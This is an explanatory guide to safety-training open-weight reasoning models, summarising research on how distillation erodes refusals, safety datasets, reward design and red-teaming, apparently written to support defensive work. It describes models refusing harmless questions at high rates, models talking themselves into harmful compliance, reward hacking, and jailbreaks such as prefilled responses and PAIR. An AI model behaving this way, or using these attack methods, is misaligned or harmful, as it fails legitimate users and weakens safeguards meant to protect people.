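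A developer can look for a cliff with little extra work, since the probe is small and open weights give full access to internal states. If the score stays high through the trace and then drops, the training examples should include complete responses that continue the refusal into the answer. If the score never rises, the model may not detect the danger at all, and a few hundred examples are unlikely to be enough.

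### How distillation and later training erode safety

When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven of their chat models on harmless school maths problems, refusals weakened substantially in only one. Alpaca, a common dataset of general instructions and answers, did more damage, weakening refusals in all seven. The responses a model is trained to imitate seem to matter more than their subject.

This helps explain the results of *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after two kinds of reasoning training: supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Across five sets of direct harmful requests, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of about 3.

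Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt along several paths of reasoning. Let *p*(*r*) be the probability that it takes path *r* before training, *g*(*r*) the chance that the path earns the reward, and *s*(*r*) the chance that it is safe. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible result of such training is:

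New probability of *r* ∝ *p*(*r*) × *w*(*r*), where *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*) ÷ β)

Training therefore makes rewarded paths more common but creates no new ones. The change in the model's average safety works out as:

Change in safety = Cov(*s*, *w*) ÷ E[*w*]

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures whether safe paths also tend to be rewarded, and E[*w*] is the average weight, both taken over the original model's paths. If safety and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this guarantee because it pushes the model towards text that someone else wrote.

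The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training on algebra could not affect the response to a question about weapons. In a real network, the same weights handle both, so the formula shows why reinforcement learning might weaken refusals less but does not guarantee that it will.

The average also combines models that changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially gave harmful answers to 62.6% of 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails dataset, and one form of reinforcement learning reduced this to 38.0%. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest model at the start, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase too large to put down to chance. Supervised fine-tuning raised that model's rate much more, to 27.5% and 50.3% in two versions made by other groups.

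Yong and Bach's results are a further reason for caution. They list two of their nine models as trained only by reinforcement learning, and both became far more compliant. One of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron model, was actually built on a distilled DeepSeek model and could have inherited that model's weakness. That explanation doesn't apply to the other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a common way to make a small reasoning model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models, made by distillation and other methods, with five instruction-tuned ones of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On HADES, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 80% for instruction-tuned models and 20% for distilled ones.

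Some of that gap may come from the starting model rather than the reasoning training. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on base models that had never had instruction training, such as Qwen2.5-14B. They also list Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a starting point, the model that Cho and colleagues found so unsafe before any reasoning training. A distilled model built on one of these never had the refusals of the instruction-tuned model it is compared with. A developer should therefore test the exact model that the reasoning training started from. If that model was already poor at refusing harmful requests, there is little to restore, and the reasoning model needs full safety tuning.

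Other measurements from Kini and colleagues show that training can damage one behaviour and improve another:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Supervised fine-tuning on traces | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

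After seeing three examples of how to protect personal details, instruction-tuned models leaked such details 22% of the time. Distilled models leaked them less often (5%), while models fine-tuned on traces leaked them more often (83%).

The models fine-tuned on traces belong to the same s1.1 family that helped with most harmful requests in Yong and Bach's tests. They also refused most harmless moral questions, so a rise in refusals does not prove that a model has become safer. The columns are not a clean comparison of training methods, because each combines three or four models trained with different recipes, and DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning to make its distilled models.

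Kini and colleagues suggest tracking how far a model has drifted from its starting point. Their measure, KL divergence, is large when the new model often writes things that the old one would have found unlikely. For a reasoning model, it has two parts:

Total drift = drift in the traces + average drift in the answers, given the traces

Drift is a crude warning sign because traces are long, so small changes in each token can add up to a large total even when the answers hardly change. On the toxicity prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model drifted about as far as the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), although distilled models were on average much less toxic. Rerunning the safety tests after each stage of training would be more informative.

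Li and colleagues also found large safety losses after distillation. Under one attack using AdvBench prompts, the harmful response rate was 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% for DeepSeek's distilled 70B Llama. But when DeepSeek distilled a later version of R1 into Qwen3-8B, the rate under a similar attack using SORRY-Bench prompts fell from 16.1% to 9.0%. The difference may come from the teacher model, since a student trained on its reasoning traces also learns whatever safety reasoning they contain.

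If the starting model was safe, the most direct remedy is to change the training that made it less safe. The developer can remove traces that end in harmful answers, add safety examples to the training data, or teach more of the reasoning through reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues showed that safety tuning afterwards can also work, but it has to undo damage that better training data might have prevented.

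### When reasoning makes a model safer

There is also good evidence that reasoning can strengthen refusals. Before it answers, a model that reasons can notice a disguised request, consider what the user is really asking for and decide to refuse. Li and colleagues at Huawei compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families on five sets of harmful requests, using 56 jailbreak techniques and further attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. The three safest were all reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. But DeepSeek's distilled models, which also reason, belonged to one of the three weakest families.

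The ranking depends heavily on how models perform under the worst attack. For each of the five sets of requests, Li and colleagues took the highest success rate that any of these further attacks achieved against a model, then averaged the five rates. The most effective attacks supplied the opening words of the model's response, which is easy to do with open weights. Reasoning helped most against these attacks, lowering the average success rate of the strongest one by 5.8 percentage points. The effect on gpt-oss-120b was much larger. On AdvBench, the strongest attack succeeded 35.2% of the time with full reasoning off and never with it on.

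Without these attacks, reasoning often made models less safe. The table shows how four models that can run with or without reasoning performed on SORRY-Bench, which includes some reworded and disguised requests. Li and colleagues count a response as harmful if either the trace or the answer is harmful.

| Model | Harmful answer, reasoning on | Harmful trace or answer, reasoning on | Harmful response, reasoning off |
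|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Average | 10.8% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

Most of the average gap comes from the traces. In final answers alone, reasoning raised the harmful rate from 9.3% to 10.8%. However, Qwen3-32B's final answers were nearly twice as likely to be harmful with reasoning, while GLM-4.5-Air was safer with reasoning whether or not traces were counted. The effect also depends on how requests are worded. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.6 refused almost every plain AdvBench request with or without reasoning, but refused fewer adversarially reworded ones when reasoning.

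Reasoning ability alone cannot explain these differences. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was much safer than the instruction-following version built on the same base model, but in Mistral's Ministral 3 family, the instruction-following version was safer. The developers' later training must have made the difference in both cases.

The most convincing explanation is that reasoning improves safety when the developer has taught the model to reason about safety. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to consider a written safety policy before it answers. A model trained only on mathematics has learned to keep working until it finds a solution, and may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve. Li and colleagues' ranking fits this explanation but cannot establish it, because developers do not disclose enough about their safety data for a fair comparison.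 Yong and Bach's retraining experiment is stronger evidence, because the only change was the addition of 50 examples of safety reasoning.

A developer can test whether reasoning strengthens or weakens a particular model's refusals by running the baseline with reasoning on and off. If the model refuses more often without reasoning, something in the trace is undermining its refusals, and the developer can check the failed traces for excuses or a late drop in the refusal score. If it refuses less often without reasoning, as gpt-oss-120b did under attack, its safety depends on the trace, and shortening or disabling the reasoning to save money may make the model less safe.

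## Giving the model its first safety training

A developer can begin safety tuning once it knows how often its model complies with harmful requests and has some idea why. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning, and some then add reinforcement learning. On standard tests, 1,000 good examples and less than an hour of training can eliminate most of a small model's harmful answers. It is much harder to do this without also teaching the model to refuse harmless requests.

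### How DeepSeek trained R1 for safety

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness only briefly, at the very end of its training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe four stages of post-training. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on several thousand readable reasoning traces. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, code, science and logic. Next came fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 taught reasoning and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and only here did harmless responses earn a reward:

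Reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The language reward discouraged the model from mixing languages in its traces. The general reward came from one of two reward models, depending on the question. A helpfulness model scored answers to 66,000 questions, and a safety model scored responses to another 12,000. DeepSeek had trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model evaluated the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

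These general questions entered training only in the final 400 steps. DeepSeek kept this part short because a model trained for long against a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of behaving better, which is known as reward hacking. This is less of a risk with maths problems because a program can check the model's answer against the correct one.

DeepSeek then tested the result on 1,120 safety questions in Chinese and English, first as written and then combined with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

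| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The closed models were tested with whatever filters their companies run, while R1 and V3 were tested on their own. V3 is therefore the fairest comparison for R1, and the two share a base model. R1 was somewhat less safe than V3 on plain questions and more than twice as likely to fail under jailbreaks. DeepSeek rates R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is reasonable for plain questions but not for jailbreaks.

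Rewarding R1 for safe reasoning traces did not fully work. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 scored 58% for safety when evaluators looked only at its answers and 35% when they included its traces. DeepSeek attributes much of the poor score to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, so these figures probably overstate the danger.

### Turning a policy into training examples

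Developers often teach ordinary chat models to refuse with a brief apology. For a reasoning model, each training example must also include a reasoning trace, and most recent methods use the trace to teach the model the reasons for refusing.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company first safety-trained its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI started by training a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then placed the relevant part of its written safety policy before each request and had the model reason about the policy and respond. A second model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor responses. OpenAI deleted the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to provide the reward.

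The argument for this method is that a model trained on short refusals has to work out the rules from examples, and may instead learn to react to alarming words. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless XSTest questions. Other developers could not copy the training directly because OpenAI had not published its data.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a public version and described each step in enough detail to follow. They first divided harmful requests into eight categories, such as self-harm, criminal behaviour and privacy, and wrote a policy for each, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding.

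They then collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, some written by people and others generated by language models or from templates. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. A developer repeating this step should also remove any request that appears in the tests it plans to use afterwards, or the test results will look too good.

DeepSeek-R1 received each request together with the policy for its category and wrote a trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored each result on whether it was safe, whether it applied the right rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Fewer than 6% of the examples (2,368) got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by discarding examples from the most common sources and categories, to keep the set varied.

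Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, also had R1 write the examples but gave it no detailed policy. When given one, R1 sometimes reasoned that a harmful request belonged in a less restrictive category and then complied, much like the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach observed. Zhang and colleagues instead chose clearly unacceptable requests and told R1 to refuse if it noticed an obvious risk. They discarded any response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples with plain requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks.

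Both datasets initially contained only harmful requests, so every example ended in a refusal. A model also needs examples in which it considers the policy and decides to help. Here is an invented one. The request is "Which cleaning products should I never mix?", which resembles a request for help with making a poisonous gas. The model that writes the example also sees this policy: "Do not help anyone make or use a toxic substance to cause harm. Do give safety information that helps people avoid accidents." The trace it writes is:

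> The person is asking which chemicals not to mix, so the rules on toxic substances apply. They forbid helping someone cause harm but allow advice on avoiding accidents. Manufacturers print warnings about this on the bottles, and nothing suggests that the person wants to hurt anyone. The answer should name the main dangerous combinations, explain what to do after an accident, and leave out quantities, which nobody needs to stay safe.

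The answer is:

> Bleach should never be mixed with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar and some toilet cleaners, because the mixtures give off poisonous gas. It is safest to use one product at a time, rinse the surface before using another, and keep a window open. If you have mixed two products and notice a sharp smell, it is important to leave the room and get fresh air, and to call a poison helpline if you feel unwell.

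The developer removes the policy and trains the model on the request, trace and answer. In the trace, the model notes that the request resembles a harmful one, then explains why this one is acceptable. If the training set also included the harmful counterpart, such as a request to fill a room with the gas, the model would learn which details should change its decision.

### Results from RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1

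Zhang and colleagues (RealSafe-R1) and Wang and colleagues (STAR-1) each fine-tuned five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table compares the models before and after this training. For RealSafe-R1, it gives the share of harmless XSTest questions the model fully refused, and for STAR-1, the average share of safe responses on four sets of harmful requests. The reasoning scores are averages over tests of mathematics, science, code and, for STAR-1, general knowledge.

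| Model size | RealSafe-R1: harmless questions refused | RealSafe-R1: reasoning | STAR-1: safe responses | STAR-1: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0% → 72.0% | 40.8 → 38.8 | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7B | 8.4% → 88.8% | 59.5 → 58.5 | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8B | 6.8% → 35.6% | 55.4 → 54.6 | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 4.8% → 23.6% | 68.0 → 69.1 | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
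| 32B | 4.8% → 18.8% | 71.0 → 69.9 | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

RealSafe-R1 also made the models much safer on plainly harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, which here scores compliance from 0 to 1, the 32B model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until it works, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The improvement was smaller on harmful requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The 32B model fully complied with 49.8% of these before training and 31.8% afterwards.

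After training, the 7B model refused 222 of the 250 harmless questions, and the 32B model refused nearly one in five, including a question about how best to carry out a risky plan. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals "slight", but their own figures don't support this. They suggest that the lack of harmless training examples may be responsible.

STAR-1 shows more clearly which data choices matter, because Wang and colleagues varied them one at a time. On the 7B model, their 1,000 best examples raised the share of safe responses to 93.3%, while 1,000 with middling scores raised it to 83.9%. They also tried SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples whose traces don't cite explicit policies. Training on a random 1,000 of these brought the share to 67.1%, and training on all 40,000 brought it to 70.6%. Careful filtering therefore helped far more than adding examples. Yong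 and Bach's success with 50 examples is consistent with this, at least for plainly worded requests.

The traces also mattered. When Wang and colleagues removed them from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone, safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5B model and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8B model. Ordinary chat models did better without the traces. Qwen's 7B chat model gave safe responses 97.5% of the time after training on answers alone and 93.8% after training with traces. Training examples seem to work best in the format a model already uses.

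Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal but made the models slightly less safe. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the STAR-1 requests as similar but harmless ones, and R1 wrote helpful responses to them. After filtering, 915 examples remained. On average across two models, adding these to the training set cut refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 31.1% to 21.9%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the reasoning score rose by about a point. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) mentions mixing the refusals with ordinary maths problems as another option.

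### Why estimates of the safety tax differ

Both projects claim to preserve most or all of a model's reasoning ability. In March 2025, shortly before either appeared, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on two sets of 1,000 safety examples. One set paired each harmful request with a short, fixed trace and an immediate refusal. The other came from SafeChain and had long traces.

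The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a larger relative of the model Yong and Bach retrained. Accuracy is an average over two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The harmful rate is the share of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
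| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training, and called the lost accuracy a "safety tax".

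STAR-1 is strong evidence against that conclusion. Its 32B model became much safer without getting worse on the reasoning tests, and the average loss across all five models was 1.1 points. The difference is probably mainly due to the traces. A model trained on a fixed short trace learns to stop thinking almost immediately, and it can do the same on maths problems. Huang and colleagues used the same training settings for both of their datasets, so SafeChain's longer and more varied traces are the most likely reason it harmed reasoning much less.

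It also seems to help if the traces resemble the model's own writing. A model distilled from R1 wrote the SafeChain traces. When Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on them, it lost one point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198. The other two models, which had learned to reason from different data, lost seven and eight points. RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 both used R1 to write examples for models distilled from R1, so all their models had this advantage. A developer working on another model should probably have that model, or its teacher, write the traces.

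The studies also used different learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. Huang and colleagues set theirs five times as high as Wang and colleagues did and ten times as high as Zhang and colleagues. Larger updates are more likely to overwrite existing skills. When Wang and colleagues trained their 7B model on 1,000 SafeChain examples, its reasoning score barely changed (60.4 before, 60.6 after), which fits this explanation. But that model was also smaller and distilled from R1. Nobody has yet trained one model on one dataset at several learning rates, which would show how much the learning rate matters.

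RealSafe-R1's published averages also obscure a small drop in reasoning scores, because they include TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, on which all five models improved. The reasoning scores in the earlier table leave it out, and without it four of the five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points. All five got worse at LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These losses are small, and chance may explain some of them.

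A safety tax on reasoning is therefore largely avoidable, at least for models distilled from R1. The more serious drawback of these two datasets is over-refusal, which Huang and colleagues did not measure.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own traces, including its mistakes, instead of imitating another model's. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. The model responds to the same request several times (16 in R1's case), and each response gets a score relative to the others:

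Advantage = (reward for this response − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose four responses to a harmful request receive rewards of 4, 4, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four had received 4, comparing them would provide no training signal. The most useful requests are therefore those the model sometimes handles well and sometimes badly.

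The choice of reward largely determines what the model learns. If the only reward comes from a safety classifier, a model can get full marks by refusing everything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, designed a more detailed reward and used it to train models with up to 671 billion parameters. For a harmful request:

Reward = *S* + *N* + *C* + *U*

Here *S* measures whether the trace assesses if the request is safe, and *N* whether both the trace and the answer are free of harmful content. *C* measures whether the trace and the answer agree, and *U* whether the answer offers a safe alternative as well as a refusal. Sun and colleagues weighted the parts equally, but developers can choose other weights. GPT-4o scored each part using notes that another model had prepared for that request, such as a list of harmful details to look for.

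For a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the reward is:

Reward = *S′* + *C* + *U′*

*S′* is high if the trace concludes that the request is harmless, and *U′* is high if the answer is correct and helpful. *C* is high if the trace and the answer agree that the model should help. A model that refuses such a request loses most of the reward.

Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on responses to 100 STAR-1 requests, so that it would begin by assessing safety in its traces. They then discarded requests that the model already handled well and chose mainly requests of moderate difficulty from the rest. When they chose requests at random, the training never stabilized.

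They also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. On the 7B model distilled from R1, removing *N* had the largest effect, cutting safe responses on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 66.4%. Removing *S* cut them to 89.6%, and removing *C* to 93.2%. A simpler version of GRPO that rewarded only safe responses did slightly better on WildJailbreak than the full reward, at 99.2%, but it scored only 27% for safety reasoning in the trace, compared with 78% for the full reward. The detailed reward seems more useful for improving the traces than for preventing harmful answers. Some of its advantage on traces comes from the choice of test, since the reward directly encourages the reasoning that the test measures.

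Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on the same 7B model. The table shows how often each version refused harmless requests, averaged over three tests, and how often it responded safely to harmful ones, averaged over WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
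| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR², without harmless look-alikes | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless look-alikes | 22% | 96% |

The last row is the best overall result in the table. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by only three points. The final model is also safer and less prone to over-refusal than the one trained on STAR-1, although that model was trained on the original STAR-1 set, without the 915 harmless examples. The final model still refuses more than four times as many harmless requests as the untrained model. It does worst on FalseReject, where it refuses 39% of the harmless requests, even though its harmless training examples came from the same source.

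The headline results for SAVeR² should be read with caution because the 7B safety figures in its main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless look-alikes, which refuses nearly half of all harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, the 7B model gave safe responses 98.4% of the time after SAVeR² and 78.0% after TARS, an earlier reinforcement learning method by Kim and colleagues. The over-refusal comparison leaves out TARS, so TARS may have scored lower on safety partly because it refuses less.

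#### Protecting reasoning during safety training

Sun and colleagues also tried to eliminate the safety tax mathematically. At each step of training, the safety examples suggest one change to the weights, *g*ₛ, and the reasoning problems suggest another, *g*ᵣ. If the two changes pull in opposing directions, meaning that their dot product *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, the method adjusts the safety change:

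Adjusted *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − [(*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ) ÷ |*g*ᵣ|²] × *g*ᵣ

This removes only the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. If the safety examples would move the model three steps east and one step south, and the reasoning problems would move it one step north, the adjusted safety move is three steps east. When the two changes don't conflict, the method leaves the safety change as it is. It also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so less of the safety change is removed.

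The mathematical guarantee that safety training won't harm reasoning holds only for very small steps and only for the kinds of problem included in training. In practice, the 7B model's average score on general tests fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7% despite the adjustment. The 1.5B and 14B models improved slightly on average. Without the adjustment, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 points lower in programming, but differences that small could be chance. Mixing reasoning problems into the training is easier and may provide much of the benefit.

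#### Training the full R1

The largest model Sun and colleagues trained was the full 671-billion-parameter R1. They trained it on 15,000 examples for 500 steps, using 1,024 Ascend processors. They believe this was the first safety training of a reasoning model that large, although DeepSeek had already rewarded the same model for harmlessness in the last stage of the original training.

On a benchmark that grades answers and traces separately, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4. The score for safety reasoning in the trace rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, well above Claude's 48.9%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The method works at this scale, but MMLU is a poor test of the long mathematical and programming work that R1 is known for. The over-refusal comparison used the 7B model, so it does not show how often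 the retrained R1 refuses harmless requests.

All of these rewards apply to traces that the model writes from the beginning, so the model gets no practice against attacks that supply its opening words, as some did in Li and colleagues' tests. A developer could prepare the model for such attacks by starting some training attempts with a flawed trace that already begins to justify helping with a harmful request, and rewarding the model for changing course.

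### Unsafe behaviour that survives training

A model can learn to reason about safety and still sometimes respond as it did before that training. To study this, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety traces from seven reasoning models, giving 42 combinations, and then applied reinforcement learning.

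Larger teachers wrote safer examples but did not always produce safer students. Very small teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. The strongest student, Qwen's 14B chat model, lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5B teacher. Developers therefore need to test several teachers instead of assuming that the largest is best or that a small one is good enough.

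Pathmanathan and Huang then had the trained models respond to each harmful request eight times. Many requests that had produced a harmful response on a single attempt got safe responses more than half the time. The models had evidently learned how to refuse but did so inconsistently. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, since users can retry without limit.

To find out where the harmful responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each safety-trained model with the original chat model. They gave both models the same request and response and measured how similar the models' internal states were at the last token. The states were more similar for unsafe responses than for safe ones. They interpret this as a sign that unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and has survived the training.

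They tested the idea by generating eight responses to each request and keeping the one with the lowest similarity. The table shows how much this reduced the attack success rate compared with a single response, averaged over all the models.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (role-play jailbreaks) | 28% | 22% |
| WildJailbreak | 31% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 35% | 48% |

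These are relative reductions, so a 28% reduction would take a model from a 20% failure rate to about 14%. Choosing one of the eight responses at random made little difference after fine-tuning, so the similarity measure contains information about safety. The measure was still useful after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the problem. The same method barely helped when Pathmanathan and Huang applied it to ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that the inconsistency comes from adding reasoning to a model that had none.

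The evidence that unsafe responses come from the original model is weaker. Safety training teaches a new style of refusal, with a trace that discusses the rules, and responses in that style will look less like the original model's output. Unsafe responses might therefore score as more similar to that output just because they lack the new style, whatever caused them. The students were also small chat models, and Pathmanathan and Huang trained them with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. A large reasoning model with all of its weights retrained might keep less of its old behaviour.

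Choosing among eight responses is also more useful for diagnosis than for protection. It takes eight times as much computing and needs a copy of the original model, and it lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11% after fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the weights can also skip it. A developer can still use the basic test with little computing, by running each harmful request several times and collecting those that get both safe and unsafe responses. These requests are good candidates for another round of reinforcement learning, since GRPO learns most from requests with mixed results.

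The first round of training also barely covers some situations. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 train a model to respond in writing to single requests, so it gets no practice at refusing in the middle of a long conversation, or at stopping partway through a tool-use task when its purpose turns out to be harmful.

Attacks that adapt to a model's replies can also still succeed. Pathmanathan and Huang ran PAIR for up to eight rounds against two of their student models. Safety training cut PAIR's success rate from 68% to 18% against Qwen's 7B chat model, but only from 88% to 68% against a 1B Llama model. Keeping the least similar of eight responses hardly changed either result.

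## Red-teaming the model after its first safety training

After one round of safety tuning, a model may refuse nearly every openly harmful request. That result covers only people who ask directly and accept the answer. People who want to misuse a model will reword the request, spread it over several messages or copy a trick that worked on another model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack.

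Easy tests can also make two very different models look equally safe. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1, an early reasoning model, with the chat model GPT-4o. On the standard set of harmful requests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe responses 99% of the time and o1 100%. On a harder set, GPT-4o's score fell to 71.3% and o1's to 92%, so GPT-4o failed more than three times as often as o1.

OpenAI also kept four sets of jailbreaks, one each from real ChatGPT conversations, public collections, human red-teamers and StrongREJECT. On StrongREJECT, it scored each model only against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. This is sensible because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

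Red-teaming replaces the fixed list with people and programs that adapt to the model's replies. It matters more for reasoning models because, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, they score far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

### Naming the harms and the attackers

A red team should begin by writing down what counts as a failure. Testers told only to make the model misbehave will collect easy failures, such as insults, and may never find the rare ones that matter. A useful description names the harm, the attacker and the result. For the school's homework tutor, it might be "a pupil with no technical skill gets the full answer to a graded question within 20 messages". For a dangerous subject, it would name the step the model must not help with and how much the attacker already knows.

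A model can cause some harms without being given a harmful request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers strategic deception, self-replication and how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. To test for these, the red team gives the model an ordinary task and watches what it does.

The team then fixes each attacker's skill, access and budget. The table gives an illustrative plan.

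| Attacker | Skill and access | Budget for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Copies tricks from the internet into a chat window | 10 attempts |
| Persistent amateur | Rewrites requests after each refusal and can change the system prompt | 500 attempts over a week |
| Specialist | Knows the dangerous subject, writes attack software and runs the model privately | Four weeks and a fixed amount of computing |

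An attacker who fine-tunes the weights needs a separate set of tests.

The budget has to be in the plan because almost any model fails eventually. As the *International AI Safety Report* found, ten attempts are enough for skilled attackers to succeed about half the time. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the number an attacker needs for an even chance of success is:

Attempts needed = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

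The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives some real values of *p* from a public contest in November 2026. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of them (2.8%) broke a model's safeguards. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. By the formula, an attacker would need about 231 messages for an even chance of breaking the first and six for the second. These figures are rough because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others.

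The same contest shows how much the choice of testers matters. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. Yet the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, and if each message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have broken one, so participants must have differed greatly in skill or effort. If a developer recruits ten volunteers and they find no failures, the reason may be their lack of skill or effort more than the model's safety.

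### Combining experts with automated search

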